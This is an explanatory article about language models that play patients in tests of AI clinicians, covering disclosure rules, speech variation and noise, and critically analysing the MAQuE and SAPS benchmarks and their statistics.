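# Simulated Patients for Testing AI Clinicians: Controlling What They Disclose, How They Speak and What They Get Wrong

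## What a simulated patient is and how it tests an AI clinician

A simulated patient is a language model that plays a sick person described in a written case. Researchers use simulated patients to test AI systems that interview people about their health. The system being tested, called the doctor model, asks questions, and the simulated patient answers based on the case. After a limited number of exchanges, the doctor model gives a diagnosis or advice, which the researchers check against the correct answer.

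Simulated patients make it practical to test an AI clinician on many cases. A team from Harvard and Stanford ran 10,000 such conversations through its test, CRAFT-MD, in two to three days, plus 15 or 16 hours of expert checking. Harvard Medical School estimates that if people had played the patients, the acting alone would have taken about 500 hours and the expert grading 650. Simulation also means that no one is harmed when the doctor model gets a case wrong. However, a language model tends to answer any question more accurately, coherently and completely than most patients would. Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSim*, call this tendency the "idealized patient", and much of the work in this field tries to make the simulated patient less helpful.

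### The actor with a script

Medical schools needed consistent patients long before language models existed. Their answer was the standardized patient: a person who learns to portray one case the same way every time, so that students can practise on it and examiners can grade every candidate against the same illness. Wallace, Krebsbach and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualizing the ASPE standards of best practice*, credit the method to the physicians Howard Barrows and Paula Stillman. Barrows coached a performer to act as a paraplegic patient with multiple sclerosis. Stillman hired local actors to play the mothers of children who did not exist, and her students had to work out each child's illness from the mother's account. Hers is the closer ancestor of the simulated patient, which also has no body to examine and only a story to tell. Canada and the United States later made the method part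 of their national licensing examinations. (Educators often call the actor a simulated patient too, but in work on AI the phrase usually means the language model.)

The script carries over most directly. The Association of SP Educators, which represents the people who train these actors, publishes a template for case writers that divides what the patient could say into four boxes (ASPE, 2017). Box A holds the opening statement. Box B holds what the actor may offer after any open-ended question, and box C holds what the actor may say once the student raises the relevant topic. Box D holds facts the actor withholds until the student asks directly, perhaps because the patient has forgotten them or is ashamed of them. The template gives the example of a sick roommate. If the patient has similar symptoms, the roommate's illness goes in box B, because the patient will be thinking about it. If the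 symptoms differ somewhat, it goes in box C. If the patient would assume the two illnesses were unrelated, it goes in box D, and the actor mentions it only when asked about contact with sick people. The box depends on what the fact means to the patient, so a fact of great medical importance can be in box D.

Trained people do not follow such rules perfectly. Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, had physicians review video from a high-stakes exam for foreign-trained doctors in Alberta. The physicians watched six sets of six interviews for one case, a woman with an ectopic pregnancy. In one set, the actor volunteered details of her complaint in every interview, which made the exam easier for those candidates. No actor in the other five sets ever did this.

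### Why exam questions cannot test asking

A typical licensing-exam question gives the patient's age, symptoms, history and test results in one paragraph, then asks for the diagnosis. The model doesn't have to interview the patient or filter out most irrelevant details. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes language models' scores on these questions as near-perfect, but they don't show whether a model would have thought to ask for the details it was given.

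*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of the difference, because it gave the same cases to fifteen models in several forms. Removing the multiple-choice options lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points, and rewriting the paragraph as a structured record lowered it by only a few more. Making the models obtain the same facts from a simulated patient then lowered it by a further 13 to 39 points. GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32%, and Kimi K2.5, the best of the fifteen in conversation, fell from 72% to 42%. Since the facts were identical, the last drop was due to the interview.

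Other tests gave similar results. In *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024), models' accuracy on exam questions only weakly predicted their accuracy on the same kind of case in conversation. According to the summary in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), simply prompting models to ask follow-up questions in the MediQ benchmark made their diagnoses worse.

Mohamed's team had three resident physicians interview the same simulated patient on 60 hard cases. The residents averaged 48% correct in about seven turns, and five models averaged 27% in about twelve. The residents' score suggests that the simulated patient wasn't just bad at answering, and that an interviewer who knew what to look for could get the needed information from it. None of the five models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, is close to the current frontier, so the size of the gap between them and the residents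 is already out of date.

### The set-up, step by step

A test begins with a case record, the written facts that the simulated patient must stay true to. Mohamed and colleagues had GPT-4o copy the facts of each exam question into a form with 24 slots, and three resident physicians then corrected every form against the original text. Their cases came from licensing and entrance exams and from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Such cases are convenient because they have an agreed answer, but their writers leave out most irrelevant details, so the simulated patient has few to bring up.

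Hospital records are real and messier than exam cases. Schmidgall's team used both exam cases and records from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital patients. Their best doctor model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 62% on the exam cases and 43% on the hospital ones. But hospital data can overrepresent some kinds of patient. Li and Lebai Lutfi, in *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, a review of 39 studies, note that the widely used MIMIC-III data lean towards intensive care, and people who type their symptoms into a chatbot are rarely in intensive care.

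The remaining option is to write cases from scratch. In *Doctorina MedBench*, Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues (2026) had physicians write cases that separate an opening presentation from the facts that the patient releases only in answer to a targeted question. (The researchers work for the company behind one of the two systems they compared.) GPT-5 with a plain prompt averaged less than one exchange per case and still named the right diagnosis in 87% of 254 cases. The company's own system averaged almost twelve exchanges and reached 91%. If a doctor model can diagnose that accurately from little more than the opening statement, the case does little to test how well it asks questions.

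Next the researchers instruct a language model to play the patient, usually giving it the case record with the diagnosis removed. A model that has "bleeding ulcer" in its instructions may leak the diagnosis by saying the words or shaping its answers around them. Mansouri and colleagues give another reason, which is that real patients feel symptoms without knowing their cause. The instructions also need a rule for questions that the record does not cover. According to Emory University's *case writing suggestions*, standardized patients there answer "no" to anything without a scripted answer. Mohamed's team instead had the simulated patient answer "no" when asked about a symptom missing from the record, and explicitly say "don't know" when the record could not settle the question.

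The doctor model starts with very little information, often a line or two from the chart, and questions the patient to learn more. Patients cannot supply all the information a doctor needs. In exams that use human actors, the actor may hand over a card with a test result. Schmidgall and colleagues use a separate "measurement" model that reports blood pressure or scan findings when the doctor model orders them.

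The limit on the number of turns also affects accuracy. Schmidgall's team allowed 20 turns. When they cut the limit to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, while raising it to 30 lowered accuracy slightly. In Mohamed's tests, accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns, and most models stopped before reaching the limit.

At the end, the doctor model gives a final diagnosis. In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes AgentClinic, it does this with a fixed phrase that closes the interview. Because one disease can have several names, another language model, the judge model, compares the diagnosis with the reference and outputs yes or no.

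### An invented case

The following case is an illustration, made up for the purpose. A man of 58 has a bleeding stomach ulcer. His case record holds six atomic facts, meaning items that no one could usefully divide further:

1. He has felt tired for a week.
2. His stools have been black for three days.
3. He takes ibuprofen every day for a sore knee.
4. He has a burning pain in his upper belly.
5. He had a stomach ulcer ten years ago.
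6. He nearly fainted this morning when he stood up.

Black stools can be a sign of blood from the stomach, and ibuprofen can cause ulcers and make them bleed. The patient model has the six facts but not the diagnosis.

An interview with a fully cooperative patient is short. The doctor model asks what brings him in, and he replies, "I've been tired for a week, and my stools have been black for three days." It asks about medicines, and he says, "Ibuprofen, every day, for my knee." It asks whether he has any belly pain, and he says, "Yes, a burning pain, high up." It asks whether he has ever had an ulcer, and he says, "Yes, ten years ago." The doctor model says that he probably has a bleeding ulcer and should see a doctor soon.

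This case is a full success on diagnostic accuracy, the share of cases with a correct final diagnosis. Coverage is the share of a case's atomic facts that the doctor model obtained, here five of six, or 0.83. The conversation took four turns. The doctor model missed the near-faint, which should have changed "soon" to "now", and only coverage reflects that omission.

Coverage is also a limited measure because it counts every fact equally. In Mohamed's results, the medical model HuatuoGPT filled 37% of the available slots, the most of any model, and reached 36% accuracy, while Kimi K2.5 filled only 14% and reached 42%. A few well-chosen questions can lead to better accuracy than a long list. Counting turns helps show which approach a model is taking. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) reports both coverage and interview length, and finds that some strong general models, including GPT-5,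 conduct longer interviews without gathering much more information.

The last common measure concerns the graders. Cohen's kappa expresses how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Suppose a judge model and a physician agree on 90 of 100 diagnoses, and each marks 30 as correct. Two raters marking at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), so κ is 0.32 / 0.42, or about 0.76. Mohamed and colleagues checked their judge model against the majority vote of three residents on 200 conversations not used to develop it. The model matched the majority on 88 to 90% of diagnoses, with a κ of roughly 0.70 to 0.80. That level of agreement is good enough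 to compare models whose scores are far apart, but rather coarse for ranking two that differ by a point.

### Three ways to make the patient harder

The man with black stools was easy to interview. *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three terms for ways of making a patient harder to interview. Its benchmark, MAQuE, adds its controls one after another.

**Disclosure control** means the rules that determine which facts the patient reveals, when, and in response to what. It implements the four boxes in software. Under a strict rule, the man opens with "I'm worn out" and mentions his stools only if the doctor model asks about his bowels. He might not mention the ibuprofen until it asks about painkillers.

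**Linguistic variation** changes vocabulary, register, fluency or dialect and is meant to keep the medical facts the same. "My poo looks like tar" still conveys fact 2, but "It's been a bit dark" arguably changes the case, because dark stools are common and harmless.

**Noise injection** deliberately adds imperfections such as poor recall, emotion, digression or false statements. The man may be unsure whether the problem began at the weekend or the week before. He may say he takes no medicines because he buys ibuprofen with his groceries and doesn't think of it as one. This contradicts fact 3, so it is a fabrication, meaning a medical statement by the patient that the record does not support. Fabrications can be scripted or produced accidentally by the language model, and the difference matters for scoring. A planned denial tests whether the doctor model will rephrase the question. If the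 patient model made the denial up, the doctor model may be marked down for a missed diagnosis even though it asked the right question.

### What to ask of any simulator

*Is it true to the record?* This is the easiest of the three questions to check, because what the patient says can be compared with the record. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) had two senior physicians audit 32 simulated consultations and judge whether all the clinical content in each patient statement agreed with the source record. They found the statements highly consistent with it. For comparison, human standardized patients gave accurate history information 93.5% of the time in earlier research that Baig and colleagues cite.

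*Does it behave like real patients?* The same two physicians also judged whether a real patient could plausibly have said each thing, which is separate from the first check. A simulated patient who recites exact dates in full sentences easily passes the first check, and each reply may be plausible on its own, but a group of patients who all spoke this way would be very unrealistic. A better test would compare simulated patients with real ones, but privacy rules make recordings of actual consultations hard to get. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) therefore uses conversations with trained human actors as its reference, while acknowledging that they are an imperfect standard. Actors may differ considerably from real patients. *Consulting properly rather than acting*, an ethnographic study of medical exams, describes actors who have come to expect the checklist questions and reveal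 nothing else. In *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), twenty medical students typed to patients without knowing which were human, and rated the language model as good as the people or better. But the people were eight volunteers working from scripts, so the study did not compare the model with real patients.

*Do its results predict results with people?* A simulator could fail the second question and pass this one, if its odd patients happened to trip up the same doctor models that real patients do. It could also pass in part, by ranking doctor models correctly while getting their scores badly wrong. The ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two systems, but a regulator deciding whether the public can safely rely on one needs to know how well it actually performs. Finding that out takes a trial with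 people, such as the randomized one that a group at Oxford ran with 1,298 participants.

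## MAQuE: three patient controls added one after another

MAQuE (Medical Agent Questioning Evaluation) has all three kinds of control. Its builders at Tsinghua University also measured one doctor model's performance as they switched the controls on one after another, which helps show what each control does.

### Cutting a case into units

Gong and colleagues took most of their cases from existing collections. MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions, supplied 1,257, and DiagnosisArena, which draws on medical journals, supplied 915. CRAFT-MD supplied 140 skin cases, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases in AgentClinic supplied 92. The researchers added 420 synthetic cases in specialties with few cases. They report a total of 3,000 patients across 21 specialties, but the counts in their table add up to 2,824.

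GPT-4o then split each case into atomic information units, MAQuE's name for atomic facts. Each unit has to make sense alone, so a time expression stays with the event it describes. In the example that Gong's team gave GPT-4o, one phrase about a young man with a painful, recurring rash becomes six units, including his age, sex and race. Split this finely, the six facts about the man with the bleeding ulcer would become about ten, because his age, sex and sore knee would each count separately.

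Coverage weights all facts equally, which is more of a problem when records are split finely. One MAQuE patient is a 65-year-old farmer with a dry, painful lower lip, and the correct diagnosis is actinic cheilitis (sun damage to the lip). Two of the eleven units in his record describe his lips as dry, in slightly different words. His job and earlier skin cancers are the strongest clues to sun damage, but each counts only as much as the fact that he has tried Vaseline.

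### The man with black stools, four ways

Before Gong's team adds any control, the "basic" patient model, GPT-4o-Mini, receives the whole record. It is instructed to reveal only what the doctor asks for, to answer a general question about symptoms with the main complaint alone, and to express uncertainty when the record has no answer. When the doctor asks what brings him in, the man says only, "I've been feeling tired." The weakness of this method is that it depends on GPT-4o-Mini to withhold facts that are in its prompt.

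**Disclosure control** addresses this by splitting the work between two model calls. The first receives the doctor's question and the list of units, and copies out up to three relevant ones. The second writes the reply from those units alone. Suppose the doctor model asks, "What symptoms have you had?" Four of the man's facts are symptoms: the tiredness, the black stools, the belly pain and the near-faint. The first call can pass on only three, so if it leaves out the near-faint, the reply cannot mention it and the doctor model has to ask another question to learn about it.

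The limit of three probably mattered less than matching facts to questions. A MAQuE record averages about 27 units, weighted by the number of cases from each source. In the test with disclosure control, the doctor model asked almost nine questions and obtained 44% of the units. If the test cases had average length, that is about 12 units, or 1.3 per question.

**Linguistic variation** gives each patient a randomly chosen way of speaking, tied to the patient's ID so that it stays the same from run to run. The patient now answers in one or two short sentences. Asked about his bowels, the man might say, "Yeah, gone proper dark, that has," or, in a vaguer style, "Things aren't right when I go." The instructions forbid him to add information but not to leave it out, so the vaguer answer can omit the colour, which was the clue.

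**Noise injection** gives the patient an emotion, an intensity from 1 to 5 and a cognitive state, such as poor recall. Before each reply, the model re-estimates the emotion's intensity based on the doctor's question, so a confrontational question can make the patient more upset and a reassuring one can calm him. Another rewrite then adds phrases like "I think" or "maybe" to randomly chosen replies. When asked about medicines, the man might still disclose fact 3 but sound less certain, saying, "I'm really frightened. I take something for my knee, ibuprofen, I think."

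The noise is milder than its description suggests. Gong's team writes that emotion can affect the patient's factual accuracy, but the prompt tells the patient model never to make up new information. The man may be unsure when his stools turned black, but he has no instruction to deny taking ibuprofen. The team also lists misunderstanding of multi-part questions as noise. If the doctor model asked about belly pain and past ulcers together, the man might answer only about the pain. But MAQuE instructs doctor models to ask one question per turn, so this misunderstanding will rarely occur if they comply.

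### How the doctor models scored

A consultation lasts at most ten rounds, and the doctor model can end it sooner. The model also receives a list of possible diagnoses. For the man with the ulcer, these might be bleeding ulcer, bowel cancer, haemorrhoids and iron-deficiency anaemia, which would give the model reason to ask about his stools before he has mentioned them. Doctors don't get such a list with real patients, so MAQuE's accuracy scores probably overstate the models' diagnostic ability, as scores did on the multiple-choice exam questions that Mohamed and colleagues used.

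In the main comparison, the models under test only ask the questions. GPT-5 then reads each conversation and picks the diagnosis. Gong's team separated the two tasks because a model that asks poor questions can still score well if it is good at diagnosis. GPT-5 was right in 40.4% of cases when given only the chief complaint and in 85.2% when given the full record, which provides a floor and a ceiling for the scores.

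GPT-4o was the best questioner, at 69.2%, about 64% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. It obtained only 37% of the units. GPT-5-Chat reached 68.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 66.2%. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B reached 46.4%, so its questions added only six points to the score GPT-5 reached from the opening complaint alone. Even after 20 rounds, GPT-4o was still below the ceiling.

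Stopping too early hurt some models. DeepSeek-V3 asked about five questions per case and reached 55.5%, while Qwen3-8B, which is nearly 80 times smaller, asked almost ten and reached 65.0%. Some medical models did well when different models diagnosed from the same conversations, but were poor at asking questions themselves.

### Switching the controls on

In the layering experiment, GPT-4o-Mini was the doctor model and also made the diagnosis, so the scores are not comparable with those in the main comparison. Gong's team started with the basic patient and added the controls in a fixed order.

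| Patient | Accuracy | Coverage | Questions | Coherence | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.576 | 0.513 | 8.77 | 0.729 | 0.415 |
| + disclosure control | 0.568 | 0.438 | 8.85 | 0.694 | 0.414 |
| + linguistic variation | 0.520 | 0.397 | 9.30 | 0.913 | 0.434 |
| + noise injection | 0.514 | 0.395 | 9.25 | 0.825 | 0.717 |

Disclosure control caused the largest loss of coverage but barely changed accuracy. Either the diagnosis didn't need most of the withheld facts, or the list of options made up for their absence. Linguistic variation came with the largest loss of accuracy, almost five points. Noise injection changed coverage and accuracy by no more than a point each, but the empathy score rose from 0.434 to 0.717.

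Gong and colleagues attribute the jump to unclear or emotional replies, which they say encourage the doctor model to attend to the patient's feelings. That is plausible, and it means the score depends partly on the patient. The scoring guide gives two points out of five to questions that only gather information, and five to questions that calm the patient. When the patient shows no fear, the doctor model has little to calm. Empathy scores from tests with different patients therefore can't be compared, even for the same doctor model.

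The rise in coherence, from 0.694 to 0.913, may have a similar cause. The judge model takes marks off when the doctor model asks again for something the patient has already clearly stated. When the patient speaks vaguely, a repeated question can pass as a reasonable follow-up.

### Which of these changes could be chance

The paper doesn't say how many cases each run used, but it was probably 500, because 19 of the 20 accuracy figures in its tables are exact multiples of 0.002. If so, GPT-4o-Mini was right in 288 cases with the basic patient, then in 284, 260 and 257 as the three controls were added.

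The standard error of the difference between two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, each measured on n cases, is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With n = 500 and accuracies near 0.55, the standard error of a difference is about 0.031, so a difference has to be larger than about 0.06 to pass the usual 95% test. The drops in accuracy from disclosure control (0.008) and noise injection (0.006) are far below that threshold, and the drop from linguistic variation (0.048) is also below it. The total drop from the basic patient to the patient with all three controls is 0.062, which is roughly at the threshold.

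This formula treats the runs as separate samples, which is too strict if the same 500 patients appeared in each. They probably did, since the ID fixes each patient's traits. The test then depends on how many diagnoses switched between correct and incorrect from one run to the next, which Gong and colleagues don't report. Adding linguistic variation led to a net loss of 24 correct diagnoses, which passes the test if fewer than about 150 of the 500 switched. The net loss was four for disclosure control and three for noise injection. Even if no other diagnoses switched, chance would produce a result that lopsided at least one time in eight.

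If the runs used all 2,824 cases, the standard error falls to about 0.013. The effect of linguistic variation is then clearly larger than chance would explain, but the effects of the other two controls still aren't.

The evidence on coverage is stronger. The paper doesn't report how much coverage varied between patients, but the variation would be greatest if each patient revealed either everything or nothing. Even then, the standard error would be about 0.031, and the loss of 0.075 under disclosure control would be more than twice that. The further loss of 0.041 under linguistic variation would be less than twice the standard error in that extreme case, but more than twice with a more realistic spread.

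The same calculation weakens two other results in the paper. Gong's team tried to improve GPT-4o-Mini's interviewing by giving it a checklist of what a doctor should cover and, separately, by having it reason step by step before each question. They report that both significantly reduced accuracy. The drops were 14 and 17 cases out of 500, well within the margin of error unless very few diagnoses changed.

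MAQuE also scores robustness, meaning how evenly a doctor model performs across specialties. Robustness rose from 0.841 with the basic patient to 0.870 with all three controls, while accuracy fell. But the 500 cases cover 21 specialties, or about 24 cases each, so chance alone would make accuracy vary between specialties by about ten points. Under the paper's formula, that much variation gives a robustness score of about 0.85.

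### What a fixed order can show

Three controls can be combined in eight ways, including none, and MAQuE tested four of them. It did not test a patient who speaks vaguely but discloses freely, or one who is frightened but articulate. The effect of linguistic variation was therefore measured only in patients who already had disclosure control, and the effect of noise injection only in patients who already had both other controls.

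That matters because one control can hide the effect of another. Suppose disclosure control has already kept the near-faint out of the conversation. Making the man unsure when it happened then doesn't hurt the doctor model's performance, because the model never heard about the near-faint. If noise injection had been added before the other controls, the same uncertainty might have had a measurable effect. Noise that does little at the end of the sequence could still do harm on its own, and finding out requires testing behaviours separately and in pairs, as MedDialBench does. The order of the steps doesn't affect the comparison between the basic patient and the patient with everything switched on.

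The steps also change more than their names suggest. Linguistic variation introduces a limit of one or two short sentences, so some of its effect on accuracy may come from shorter answers. The printed prompt for noise injection omits the instruction to reveal only what the doctor asks for, which could make an anxious patient more forthcoming. The prompts for linguistic variation and noise injection also have a slot for the patient's profile, where the disclosure-control prompt has one for the selected units. If the team filled that slot with the whole record, the later patients lost their disclosure control. Coverage kept falling, which suggests that they kept it, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

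### One model as patient and judge

GPT-4o-Mini plays every patient in MAQuE and scores everything except accuracy, robustness and the counts of questions and tokens. In the layering experiment, it also played the doctor and the diagnostician.

The risk is greatest for coverage. To score it, the judge model reads the patient's answers next to the list of units and marks each unit yes or no. For example, when the man replies that things aren't right when he goes, a judge with "black stools for three days" on its list may match the reply to that unit, especially if the same model wrote the reply. A clinician without the list would have no reason to think of black stools. These errors would make vague speech look less harmful than it is. One scoring rule adds to the problem by giving credit when the doctor model clearly asked about a unit, however poor the answer was. Another has the opposite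 effect because it treats "not sure" as not covered.

Gong's team checked the judge model's scores against the preferences of seven annotators without medical training, who compared pairs of conversations, 208 conversations in all. The correlations were 0.99 for empathy, 0.92 for adherence to the doctor's role, 0.85 for coherence and 0.66 for clarity. But the conversations came from only four doctor models, and a correlation of 0.99 between five-point scores and votes for left, right or tie suggests that the researchers compared the four models' averages. If so, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and only empathy does. GPT-4o-Mini wasn't one of the four doctor models, so the check doesn't test whether it favours its own questions. The check also left out coverage. Gong's team didn't measure how often the patient's replies stayed true to the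 record, which VeriSim checks during the conversation.

Accuracy is safer because a program matches the chosen option to the correct one. But the accuracy figures in the layering experiment have a similar problem. GPT-4o-Mini may interpret its own vague phrasing more easily than another model's or a person's, in which case the five-point loss underestimates the effect of linguistic variation.

*AutoMedic* (2025) merges the patient and judge roles further than MAQuE does, by having the patient model rate the doctor's empathy from 1 to 5 when the conversation ends. *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (2026) uses four judge models and a group of nursing experts, all scoring on the same five-point scale. A simple test for MAQuE would be to rescore the saved conversations with a judge from another developer and see whether the coverage figures change.

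### Newer doctor models

Published MAQuE scores cover no models released after 2025. The only later set comes from the same Tsinghua group's *Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained the small model Qwen3-8B to interview patients by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good performance. It practised on 100,000 simulated dialogues, with other copies of Qwen3-8B playing the patient and giving the reward. On MAQuE, Doctor-R1 reached 60% accuracy, level with GPT-4.1 and a little above Grok-4 (58%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (57%). GPT-5 led with 67%. Doctor-R1, whose training reward explicitly included empathy, scored 94 out of 100 for empathy, against 43 for Qwen3-8B before training and 48 for GPT-5.

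These accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests runs of 100 cases. At that size, a difference between two models has to be larger than about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance variation, so the scores aren't enough to rank these five models.

They are also hard to combine with the original results. GPT-5-Chat scored 68.4% in Gong's paper and 67% in Lai's, which agree well. Qwen3-8B scored 65% in Gong's and 49% in Lai's, a gap too large to be chance even with 100 cases. One possible reason is the diagnostician, which Lai and colleagues don't specify. If each model diagnosed from its own conversations, Qwen3-8B would have lost GPT-5's help, while GPT-5 would have lost almost nothing.

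## SAPS: answering according to the kind of question asked

MAQuE's patient matches every kind of question to facts in the record. An earlier design, the State-Aware Patient Simulator (SAPS), first works out what kind of question the doctor model has asked. Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*. The "state" is the class of the doctor's latest turn, one of ten.

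### From question to reply

The doctor's first turn is always a greeting, and the patient answers it with his main symptoms and concerns. SAPS processes each later turn with up to three separate prompts to a language model. The first has the model classify the turn as a question, a piece of advice, a request for a physical action, an off-topic remark or the end of the consultation. For questions and advice, the second has it decide whether the turn is specific. A question is specific if it names a body part, symptom, sensation or situation, and questions about past illness, surgery or family history always count as specific. For specific turns, the third has the model search the case record and either copy out the passage that answers the question or report that there isn't one.

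Liao's team calls a question effective if it is specific and the record contains the answer, ineffective if it is specific but the record doesn't contain the answer, and ambiguous if it is too broad. Advice has the same three classes. The other four of the ten classes are greetings, physical requests, off-topic remarks and the end of the conversation.

A final model call writes the reply from the conversation so far, a rule for the turn's class and, only if the turn is effective, the passage that the third prompt copied from the record. If the doctor model asks the man with the bleeding ulcer, "Have your stools changed colour?", the final call receives the fact about black stools and a rule to answer with it. For "Do you have a cough?" it receives no facts and a rule to deny the symptom or express uncertainty. For "What other problems do you have?" it receives a rule to ask the doctor to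 be more specific.

As in MAQuE, the call that writes the reply can't leak facts it never receives, but it also can't correct an earlier mistake. If the third prompt fails to connect "Any trouble when you go to the toilet?" with black stools, the man will deny a symptom he has, and the doctor model may miss the diagnosis even though it asked a good question.

SAPS treats advice to have a test as another question, because a simulated consultation can't include a real examination. If the doctor model recommends an endoscopy and the record contains the report, the patient gives the result. Liao's team found that its hospital records stated the diagnosis outright, so a well-chosen suggestion could reveal it. Later systems keep such results away from the patient. In *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a hospital simulation, the patient knows only his symptoms, history and visible signs,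 and test results appear after the doctor model orders them. *ClinEnv* (2026) divides each hospital record among a patient, a nurse, a laboratory and a keeper of past discharge summaries.

### Six tests of a patient

Liao's team also wrote six tests of whether a simulated patient follows the rules. The examples below apply the tests to the man with the ulcer.

| Test | Doctor model's turn | Passing reply | Failing reply |
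|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: gives the fact requested | "How long have your stools been black?" | "For three days." | "I couldn't tell you." |
| Passive: adds nothing to it | "Do you take any medicines?" | "Ibuprofen, every day, for my knee." | "Ibuprofen, and I had an ulcer ten years ago." |
| Cautious: reveals nothing when the question has no answer in the record | "Do you have a cough?" | "No." | "No, but my stools have been black." |
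| Honest: invents nothing when the question has no answer in the record | "Did your father have stomach trouble?" | "Not that I know of." | "Yes, he had an ulcer too." |
| Guidance: asks for a narrower question | "Where do you feel unwell?" | "Could you ask about something in particular?" | "My belly burns, and I nearly fainted today." |
| Focus: turns down physical requests and off-topic talk | "Lie on your side and press your belly." | "We're online, so I can't do that." | "I've done it, and it hurts." |

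The last row shows how far the rules can depart from ordinary behaviour, since a man at home can easily lie on his side and press his belly.

The accuracy score is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the reply. This crude measure favours simulated patients that recite the record. If the reference is "His stools have been black for three days", then "My stools have been black for three days" matches seven of eight words and scores 0.875. "They've looked like tar since Tuesday" scores zero, although it may be closer to what a patient would say.

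The passive score also counts words:

Passive = P(reply, whole record) − P(reply, relevant passage)

Here P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the given text. When the man mentions his old ulcer unprompted, the first term rises but the second does not, so leakage raises the score. Yet Liao's team says that low scores indicate leakage, so either the formula or the description is reversed.

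For honesty, guidance and focus, a reply passes if it contains any word from a preset list. "No fever, but I've been vomiting blood" would count as honest, because it contains a negative word, even if the record never mentions vomiting.

### The comparison with people

To compare SAPS with people acting as patients, Liao's team took 50 real hospital cases. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient for ten rounds per case and wrote questions of the preset types. Human reviewers corrected the answers and class labels. This produced 4,000 test questions, 80 per case.

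SAPS came closer to the human actors than the other simulators did, and it did better than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on all six tests. It classified the doctor's turns slightly less accurately than people did, but its scores were steadier than theirs as the conversations grew longer.

These results show that SAPS follows its rules about as well as a person would, but not that it resembles a sick person, because the tests score both people and models against SAPS's own definition of a correct reply. Consistency is useful in an exam, but real patients are less consistent.

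Liao's team then used SAPS to test doctor models from 2023, which are now old. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 64% on 50 hospital cases and 53% on 150 exam cases, and it obtained 39% and 34% of the information in the records. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was 60% and 41% accurate. With 50 cases, each hospital score has a standard error of about seven points, so the four-point gap between the two models on those cases could be due to chance.

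### Simpler ways to hold facts back

SAPS needs up to four model calls per reply. The simplest alternative is a single prompt with an instruction to answer only what the doctor asks, as in MAQuE's basic patient. Kozlova and colleagues built the patient for Doctorina MedBench the same way, with instructions to be concise and not to volunteer facts. They did not keep the prompt's exact wording, so no one can reproduce that patient precisely. SAPS outperformed plainly prompted GPT-4, which supports using the extra calls, but newer models may follow a single instruction well enough to remove much of that advantage.

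*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes ROUNDS-Bench, a benchmark that controls disclosure by dividing each of 468 cases into six sections. The patient opens with the basic personal details and the chief complaint. The other four sections cover the present illness, past history, physical examination and test results. The doctor model has ten turns, and in each it can request one of the first three or one specific test. The patient model, Qwen2.5-32B, returns the matching text word for word and releases nothing in response to a request such as "Tell me everything".

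This makes the patient easy to reproduce, but it barely tests the doctor model's questions about symptoms. One request for the present illness would release the man's black stools, belly pain and near-faint, and a request for his past history would add the old ulcer. The doctor model's prompt also lists the sections it can open. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.75 percentage points when the 15 models had to request the information instead of reading it all at once, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 65% to 49%. Because the history takes only two requests, much of that loss probably comes from choosing the wrong tests or stopping too soon. The drop is weak evidence of whether a model would think to ask a tired man about his stools.

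### Revealing too much and refusing a fair question

Most of these rules address a patient who reveals too much. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing among the most common problems with simulated patients, and *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) calls unprompted oversharing a documented problem for realism. If the man answers "What brings you in?" with all six facts, the doctor model gets them without having to ask, as it would in an exam question. Liao's team also saw doctor models repeat vague questions to get more information from patients that disclosed too freely, so SAPS has the ambiguous class.

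But SAPS withholds too much. Its prompt gives "Where do you feel uncomfortable?" as an example of an ambiguous question, though almost any patient could answer it. Doctors ask open questions to hear what the patient thinks is important before narrowing down. The template for human actors lists facts to offer after any open question, but SAPS has no equivalent after the greeting. If the doctor model asks the man, "Is anything else bothering you?", a human actor might mention his black stools, but SAPS would have him ask for a more specific question.

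None of the six tests can detect this error, because a refusal passes the guidance test. The error can also change how doctor models behave. Liao's team found that many early questions were ambiguous and that the better models quickly asked fewer of them after the patient's replies. The team treats this as an improvement in questioning, but it may partly be adaptation to a patient who won't answer open questions. A doctor model that kept this habit with real patients would interview them by checklist.

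MAQuE's basic patient takes a middle course, answering a general question with only the chief complaint. A better rule would release one or two facts that matter to the patient and leave the rest for follow-up questions. Someone would have to mark those facts in each record, as case writers already do for human actors.

### When the record has no answer

A case record covers only a small part of what a doctor might ask. In Liao's tests on hospital cases, 91% of GPT-4's questions were specific, but only 23% of all its questions had answers in the record. About 68% were therefore specific questions with no answer in the record, and the proportion was the same on the exam cases. Most of the replies GPT-4 received depended on the rule for missing facts.

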